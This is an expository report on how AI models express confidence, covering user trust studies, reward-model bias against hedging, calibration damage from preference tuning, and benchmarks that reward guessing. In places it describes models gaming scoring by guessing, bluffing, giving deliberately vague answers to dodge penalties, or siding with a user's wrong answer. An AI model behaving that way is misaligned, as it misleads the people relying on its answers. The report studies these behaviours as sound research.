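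The largest of these experiments compared words with percentages. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no sign of confidence. Others saw a label ("high" or "low"), a percentage (85% or 30%), a list of sources, or sources together with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach."

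Participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5), and there was no clear evidence that percentages influenced them more than labels did. Percentages got the lowest trust ratings, though the differences were small. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. This is reasonable, because a confidence label adds no useful information once the reader knows the answer is wrong.

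Trust fell more on average after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones (0.57 points against 0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Most of the difference may have a simpler explanation, that the "high" labels had raised trust a little at first and learning the truth removed that gain.

The weak reactions may partly reflect confusion about what the AI's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users beforehand. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interviews.

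The design may also have weakened the effect. Each participant saw only one answer and so could not learn whether the labels were reliable. The labels were unreliable, because the researchers attached "high" and "low" to right and wrong answers alike. One low-confidence message warned of possible disagreement "in the math world" about how to divide a force by a mass, which few people would take seriously.

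Other warnings have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people were given AI advice while solving logic problems and estimating quantities from images. A standing disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words both made people less likely to follow wrong advice in at least some conditions. But they generally didn't make people better at telling when to follow the advice, and some participants grew more confident after deciding badly. Like a hedge on every answer, a warning that makes people distrust right and wrong answers equally doesn't help them tell which answers are right.

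### A number, a word and a reason

An assistant can express confidence in both words and numbers, as in the range answer about the kitchen: "Probably three to five months, 80% confident; permits are the main risk." A developer can check the number, the homeowner can see from the reason what to look into, and the word "probably" helps if she finds percentages hard to use.

Wintle and colleagues tested the combination of a word and a number. They showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability the writers could have meant. They measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20% and someone answers 1 to 15%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

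With words alone, the average overlap was 32%. When the official range appeared in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the overlap rose to 66%. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up helped much less, probably because many people don't look at them. In an earlier study by David Budescu and colleagues on climate reports, participants opened the linked table only one time in eight. An assistant should therefore put the number in the same sentence as the word.

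In a study by Budescu and colleagues, adding the official ranges in brackets raised readers' agreement with them from 27% to only 40%, though anyone who copied the range in brackets would have scored 100%. Some readers evidently kept their own idea of what the word meant, or doubted that the writers meant what they had written. The researchers suspected that political views played a part.

Warren and colleagues tested a format that included sources and a sentence about confidence, which is close to expressing confidence in words and giving a reason. Participants rated this format highest for helping them judge whether the answer was accurate, at 3.50 out of 5. They rated a confidence label in a chat bubble lowest, at 3.34. Only the difference between these two ratings was statistically significant.

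Neither experiment combined all three parts or measured what people did with the information. The three parts could also conflict, as in "almost certainly (70%)". A developer can prevent that by having the system estimate the number first and then choose the word from a fixed scale, a step that GPT-5.4 already handles well. A test of whether the combination helps would need people to act on a long series of answers and learn how each turned out, so that they could discover how often the assistant is right when it says 80%.

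## What preference tuning does to calibration

Many researchers blame the overconfidence of AI assistants on preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. They argue that pretrained models are calibrated, but raters prefer answers that sound sure, reward models pick up this preference, and training against those reward models makes assistants overconfident. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) states the claim strongly, arguing that raters penalize responses that admit uncertainty, so models earn more reward for confident assertions. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

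### What pretrained models are calibrated about

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report includes two reliability diagrams for such questions. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, but after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) they lie much further from it.

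In both cases, the researchers gave the model a question with lettered options and measured its confidence as the probability that its next token would be A, B, C or D. Users of an assistant never see these probabilities, which don't show whether the model would say "probably" at the right moments. According to Yona and colleagues, pretrained models rarely express doubt because they learned from text that sounds authoritative.

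Pretrained models also do badly when they have to state their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The pretrained versions' token probabilities had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06. When the same models stated a percentage for each option, the average was 0.39. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because in the second test the models rated every option separately, including the three wrong ones. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that these models were already poor at telling readers how sure they were before preference tuning.

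### Whether raters prefer answers that sound sure

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges in four datasets that developers use to train reward models. Each dataset contains pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones.

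Raters seem to have slightly preferred plain statements to texts with hedges or strengtheners. They chose the text with a hedge about 47% of the time (4.47 out of 9.49) and the text with a strengthener about 48% of the time. Both differences are statistically significant. This preference can still make a model sound sure, because readers take plain statements as confident. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with strengtheners.

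Hedged answers are more often wrong, so raters who picked the better answer would also reject more hedges. These counts therefore don't show that raters dislike expressions of doubt. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its preferences may not reflect what people prefer.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added hedges and strengtheners to existing answers while keeping their correctness fixed. Nine people, given the correct answers, then marked these answers right or wrong. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. People can evidently ignore a hedge when they know the truth and their task is to check an answer against it. Raters in preference tuning often don't know the truth and only have to say which answer they like better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a bias in their ratings.

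Developers also use language models as judges because they cost less than people. Most of these model judges in the same study did mark hedged answers down, even though they too had the correct answer. The table shows the share of correct answers that each judge marked correct.

| Judge | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
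| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The bias against hedged answers varies by model and task. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers. When GPT-4o had to pick the right answer from a pair, hedging the right one lowered the model's accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%. But the effect can be large when neither answer is clearly wrong. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger model's outputs beat a weaker model's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% when the stronger model's outputs contained hedges.

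These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Developers who use model judges to rank answers should still check them, because they could introduce a bias that human raters barely have.

### How reward models score doubt

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model trained on the four datasets. They had it score the opening words of possible replies to questions about countries' capitals. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86.

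The reward model scored plain replies 5.89 points higher than hedged ones. By the usual formula for reward scores, a rater would prefer the plain reply 99.7% of the time (1/(1 + e^−5.89)). In the actual ratings, people chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones, so the reward model apparently exaggerated a slight preference. Some of this may be an artifact, since the model scored fragments such as "I think it's", which hardly resemble the full texts it was trained on.

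Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one that had led a public leaderboard. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. OpenAI's 2025 ranking has the same order, with "no answer" in the middle.

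All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, they also ranked it above a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. If a reward model can identify the right answer, it is reasonable to penalize a needless hedge, but not so heavily that a wrong answer scores higher.

Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately over hedged and plain answers, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and subtracted the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. After the change, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they couldn't. The models therefore already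 contained some information about which answers warranted doubt, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it.

Fein and colleagues tested only questions with checkable answers. They didn't train an assistant with any of these reward models, so they haven't shown that the bias makes assistants overconfident.

### Training with a biased reward model

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, did this with numerical confidence. They first took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is better, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

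The tests covered two models. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B is an ordinary reward model. Tulu-2-DPO-7B is an assistant trained directly on pairs of answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model but produces an assistant that can itself score answers. When two answers differed only in their confidence score, both models consistently favored the higher score, even for bad answers. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, both models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

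Leng and colleagues also compared assistants before and after preference tuning on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Before tuning, their stated confidence was spread over the scale. Afterwards, it clustered at the top for both Tulu 2 and a version of Llama 3 8B trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method.

They proposed two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that high confidence earns more on answers that raters chose and less on answers that they rejected. For each pair, it minimizes

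−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where *R* is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training to

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, *m* is a running average of past rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer has a reward of 3 and the average is 1, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 4.6 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.4. For an answer that scores below average, high confidence lowers the reward.

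These results are for Llama 3 8B answering CommonsenseQA questions without reasoning first. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with prompts asking for confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
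| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows gives the best evidence that the reward model matters. Both versions were trained on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, but the third row used the ordinary reward model and the fourth used the corrected one. With the ordinary reward model, the assistant's ECE (22%) nearly equaled its error rate (23%). This happens when a model reports almost complete certainty every time, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

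Ordinary PPO did less harm than Leng and colleagues suggest. They write that it worsens calibration, but for Llama 3 8B the ECE fell in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 when the model reasoned step by step, probably because accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while average stated confidence stayed between 98% and 100%. For Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO mostly changed the ECE by less than 0.02 in either direction.

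Both remedies greatly improved calibration on CommonsenseQA, but neither improved discrimination. PPO-C cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 and left AUROC at 0.58, so it mainly lowered the assistant's confidence overall, as a statistical recalibration would. Its reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in *s*, so a model that expects its answer to be above average maximizes its reward by stating 100% confidence, even if it has real doubts. "Above average" refers to the reward model's score, and a high-scoring answer may be false.

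### Current models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each of their six pretrained models with its tuned version. These are the results for token probabilities on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
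| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less calibrated after tuning. Gemma 3 4B's expected calibration error (ECE) after tuning is about the same as its error rate, so it must have assigned nearly full confidence to almost every answer. In each family, the larger model had a lower ECE after tuning than the smaller one, though the two Gemma models started from different levels.

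Part of the increase comes from the chat format. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the tuned models the plain prompt used for the pretrained ones, the average ECE was 0.19, compared with 0.22 in the chat format. They also found that models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own message than in the same answer from a user. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when the models stated their confidence as a percentage. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence somewhat by showing the model its answer as if the user had written it and asking how likely it is to be right.

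Preference tuning can make token probabilities overconfident even if the reward has nothing to do with tone. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each is correct that often. If β is 1 and the first answer's reward is one point higher, its probability rises to 80%; if the reward is two points higher, it rises to 92%. The model is now overconfident unless it has also learned something about which answer is true.

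This kind of damage may be reversible. *BaseCal* (2026) describes an earlier method that rescales a tuned model's probabilities to match those of the pretrained model. Its own method recovers calibrated confidence from the tuned model's internal activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in pretrained models' activations that corresponds to confidence. Adding it to the activations of the tuned versions changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. The confidence signal seems to survive tuning, although the answers no longer express it well. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding about reward models.

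Other evidence complicates the picture:

- *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2. The chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased, so some of its apparent certainty could disappear with a different wording.
- In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that tuned models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describe this as an improvement brought about by tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it only as a comparison between two measures in tuned models, and in their own tests stated percentages got worse with tuning for all six models.
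- *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the model's own token probabilities. It improved calibration without reducing accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to do harm.

### Damage from earlier stages

Comparing pretrained and finished models can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because developers usually do instruction tuning first, which trains the model to imitate good answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that found instruction tuning and synthetic data to be the main causes of miscalibration.

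Instruction-tuning examples often sound certain. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers of certainty and doubt in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction-tuning datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Markers of certainty outnumbered hedges in all but Tülu 3. However, most markers in every dataset except Aya were neutral or ambiguous, so the counts are only weak evidence of what a model learns from the examples.

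Preference tuning may matter more for wording. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models, one that was only pretrained, one with added instruction tuning, and one that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (the best-known form of preference tuning). When asked to express confidence, the first two produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the third produced more strengtheners than hedges. All three models come from one old family, but the reversal appeared with preference tuning, as the common claim predicts.

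Tuned models also adapt their wording to the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss, or a citizen speaking to a monarch. In settings with a strict hierarchy, the models almost always expressed some level of confidence, often in both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most used only one or neither. Calibration also varied greatly between roles. Because the questions stayed the same, these changes must reflect learned habits of speech rather than knowledge.

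### Training on checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. This removes raters' tastes as a source of overconfidence but can create another source. If the program gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

Results on reasoning models, which developers train largely in this way, seem to conflict. Yona and colleagues cite work by Podolak and Verma and by Yoon and colleagues in which reasoning models express their confidence better than other models. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that reasoning models are worse at abstaining, and Zhang and colleagues, who found a wider gap between these models' performance on answerable and unanswerable questions. Yona and colleagues explain that the training rewards models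 for following a line of reasoning to an answer, so they rationalize wrong answers.

The findings are compatible. An answer with a stated confidence of 30% expresses doubt well but is not an abstention. Working through a problem may also help a model judge its answer, as it helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics. But a user benefits only if the output states the doubt, and Gani and colleagues found that the tone of the reasoning text became less faithful after such training.

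How often a model abstains depends on more than its reasoning training. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are both reasoning models, but gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more SimpleQA questions. Developers can evidently influence the abstention rate through other training choices.

### If users want decisive answers

Yona and colleagues consider the objection that assistants are decisive because users like them that way, so preference tuning is working as intended. Constant hedging slows people down and can look like incompetence, especially in writing or coding.

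Supporters of calibrated answers respond to the complaint about constant hedging by saying they don't want hedges in creative work, where invention is welcome. In long answers, an assistant can mark one doubtful date or line of code and state the rest plainly. This deals with the complaint, but not with users who ask a factual question and prefer the answer that sounds surer.

What a user likes when she reads an answer may differ from what helps her later. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game of 50 trivia questions about capital cities. In each round, players saw an AI's answer and chose either to rely on it, which gained them a point if it was right and lost them one if it was wrong, or to look the answer up, which scored nothing. They learned the result after each round. When the AI sounded sure only of its right answers and hedged only its wrong ones, players made the right choice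 97% of the time.

In another version, the AI stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and after that its wording was always accurate. Players chose correctly in only 86% of the rounds in which its wording was accurate, compared with 98% when it instead hedged five right answers. Each version had only 25 players, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. Still, unjustified confidence seems to have done more lasting damage than unjustified doubt. Someone who rates an answer before learning whether it was right can't take that damage into account.

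### Confident facts and vague opinions

Assistants can state a wrong birthday flatly and then call a political question complex. Preference tuning could produce both habits if raters mark down answers that express doubt about facts or take sides on disputed matters. Research on reward models supports the part of this hypothesis about facts, but none of the rating studies above tested disputed questions.

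Preference tuning can teach a model to avoid giving opinions even if raters don't dislike opinions in general. Suppose raters compare "Yes, the government should regulate social media" with "It's a complex issue", and half of them favor regulation. If 80% of those in favor and 10% of those against choose the first answer, it wins only 45% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the vague answer about 0.2 points higher.

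Tuning can then magnify the vague answer's small lead. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before tuning and β is 0.1, it will give the vague one 88% of the time afterward. A question about the capital of Australia doesn't divide raters this way, so a vague answer has no such advantage.

Some indirect evidence is consistent with preference tuning encouraging evasive hedging. Fein and colleagues gave reward models questions they could otherwise get right, but with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. If training rewards agreement this strongly, an assistant that doesn't know the user's politics can avoid disagreeing by staying vague. *Demands Are All You Need* found that, as expected, finished assistants hardly hedged on objective questions and hedged much more on subjective ones.

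Developers' deliberate choices could explain the same pattern. Anthropic has openly trained Claude not to reveal a political leaning, and a company can instruct its raters to prefer balanced answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people with known views to compare committed, balanced and vague answers without any instructions about balance. If the hypothesis is right, committed answers will lose mainly among raters who disagree with them, and vague answers will do best on questions that divide raters most evenly.

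## Tests that pay for guessing, and tests that pay for vagueness

Standard tests, like human raters, influence how models answer. Developers compare models by their scores on these tests, most of which count only right answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests encourage models to guess. Three of the four researchers work or used to work at OpenAI. A first version came out in September 2025, and *Nature* published the final one.

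### Why guessing pays

If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can't lower a model's score. A model that has no idea what someone's birthday is still has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over a thousand such questions, it will get about three right by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a model believes, giving some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

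"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include SWE-bench, in which models repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" can therefore score lower than an invented answer on WildBench too.

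Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, so a technique that prevents errors can look like a step backward if it also lowers accuracy.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The classic remedy, which the SAT and other exams have used, is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. If a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

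p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t = L/(1 + L), so the penalty sets how sure a model should be before it answers.

| Penalty L | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns 0, the threshold is again 75%, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above it. Developers can also build this threshold into a training reward.

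A penalty changes the result of OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, in which o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. These are their points per 100 questions:

| Penalty L | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 − 225 = −201 | 22 − 78 = −56 | 0 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 for a wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 or 3, both models score lower than a model that never answers, because even gpt-5-thinking-mini was right in only 22 of the 48 answers it gave.

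That comparison is somewhat unfair, because neither model knew about a penalty. Answering at 40% confidence makes sense if there is no penalty for errors, but not if each error loses a point. No single penalty suits every question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator.

### Stating the penalty in the question

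Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, in which each question includes its scoring rule. If right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, the prompt would include that rule and an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers lose no points, the prompt would include an instruction to give a best guess. They want developers to add such instructions to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, because separate tests for hallucination get less attention.

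To test this, they ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When both models were told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and moved ahead, with 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%.

The two runs also suggest that GPT-5-mini tended to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. Its share of declined questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave in the first run. On the questions it had declined, abstaining scored better on average than answering at any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.1.

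In their main case study, Kalai and colleagues asked which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

They tested four leading models of the time on the same SimpleQA questions. Each cell shows the average score without the check, then with it.

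| Model | No penalty, scoring unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

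On the ordinary test (the first column of scores), the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the test stated its scoring rule, the check improved every result.

But the gains in the second column of scores come from a different procedure. Because the prompt there told the models never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues had each model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether the two agreed. The check also helped when the penalty was unstated, so a penalty alone is enough to make the check worth using. Stating the penalty clearly improved the models' own decisions. Without any check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

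At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI's researchers call the missing skill "behavioral calibration", which means answering only when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. A tester can look for it by comparing error rates across several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

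### How graders treat vague answers

Penalizing wrong answers discourages them, but a model can also avoid the penalty by answering too vaguely to be wrong. Whether this helps its score depends on the grader, which in these tests is usually another language model.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert-knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the answer is 24.8. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of 24.8 and loses 3 points for an error. The table compares its expected scores under a strict grader, which requires the exact answer, and a lenient grader, which accepts anything true.

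| Response | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Probably 24.8, I'm about 80% sure" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "24.8 or 28.0" (95% likely to include the answer) | −3 | 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 |
| "Between 10 and 50" (certain to be true) | 0 | 1 |
| "It depends on the coal" | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

With the lenient grader, the least informative answers get the best scores, and raising the penalty increases their lead. The strict grader gives a vague answer the same score as an honest "I don't know". If the assistant were only 60% sure, answering "24.8" would have an expected score of −0.6, and it could avoid that loss equally well by admitting ignorance or by saying that it depends on the coal. Neither grader gives any credit for saying "about 80% sure".

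SimpleQA's grader is close to the strict one. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, uses three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Under the grading instructions that OpenAI publishes with the test, a hedged answer is correct if it contains the full right answer and doesn't contradict any of it. A wrong answer is incorrect even if the model hedges, and so is a list that mixes the right answer with wrong alternatives. A vague answer that neither gives nor contradicts the right one counts as not attempted. One example in the instructions is "more than 50k" for a paper with 120,000 citations. A useful range such as "24 to 26" would probably also count as not attempted, just like "it depends on the coal".

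Jackson and colleagues add a fourth grade, "partially correct", for accurate answers that are nearly complete but not detailed enough, such as "25" for 24.8. These answers earn no points but don't count as errors. "Between 10 and 50" doesn't clearly fit any of the four grades, because it is far from complete and "not attempted" is only for responses that give no answer. They define a correct answer as one that "fully contains" the reference answer, which by itself wouldn't exclude "24.8 or 28.0", so the grader also needs a rule for answers that list alternatives. They reduce such problems by stating the required format in each question, here one decimal place.

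Strict grading rules help only if the grader applies them. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as right, even in mathematics, which again rewards bluffing.

Testers also have to decide how to score a model that declines too often. SimpleQA's F-score, which Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes, is the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions a model gets right, and the share of its attempted answers that are right. It comes to

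F = 2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions)

A model that always abstains gets an F-score of 0, the worst possible. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 0.30 and o4-mini 0.24, so the F-score favors the more careful model. But answering a question instead of abstaining raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above half the current F-score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that threshold is only 15%, so the F-score still rewards fairly wild guesses.

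### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

AA-Omniscience has a stronger deterrent. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models can't search for the answers. The original test's prompt told them that abstaining was better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they were confident, but it didn't state a penalty.

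The main result is a net score, 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions, which amounts to a penalty of 1. A second figure, the hallucination rate, covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported this rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. In late October, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model.

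Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers. If it got 65 of 100 questions right (a number chosen for illustration), it would have answered about 21 of the other 35 incorrectly, so about one in four of its answers would be wrong.

A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the accuracy. On the version of the test in use in September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that few people would choose as a source of facts. Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% but the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

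The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, which gives a rate of 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right, still gets 10 wrong and declines 20, so its rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

The net score avoids this problem, but its ranking depends on the penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Together with their hallucination rates, those scores imply roughly the following results per 100 questions:

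| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus would lead at any penalty below about 0.5. A user who can quickly check each answer might reasonably prefer Opus, while someone who can't would be better off with Carbon.

A model that always abstained would score 0. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, that score would have placed fourth, because only three of 36 models scored above zero. The leading models have improved since then, and a model that never answered would now be far behind them.

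Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%. This partly follows Kalai and colleagues' recommendation, since a widely quoted overall score now penalizes guessing. The incentive differs between models, though, because each right answer also reduces the number of questions by which the errors are divided. With the estimates above, one more answer would raise Carbon's index score if it were at least 58% likely to be right, but for Opus the threshold would be about 84%.

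### Objections to the incentive argument

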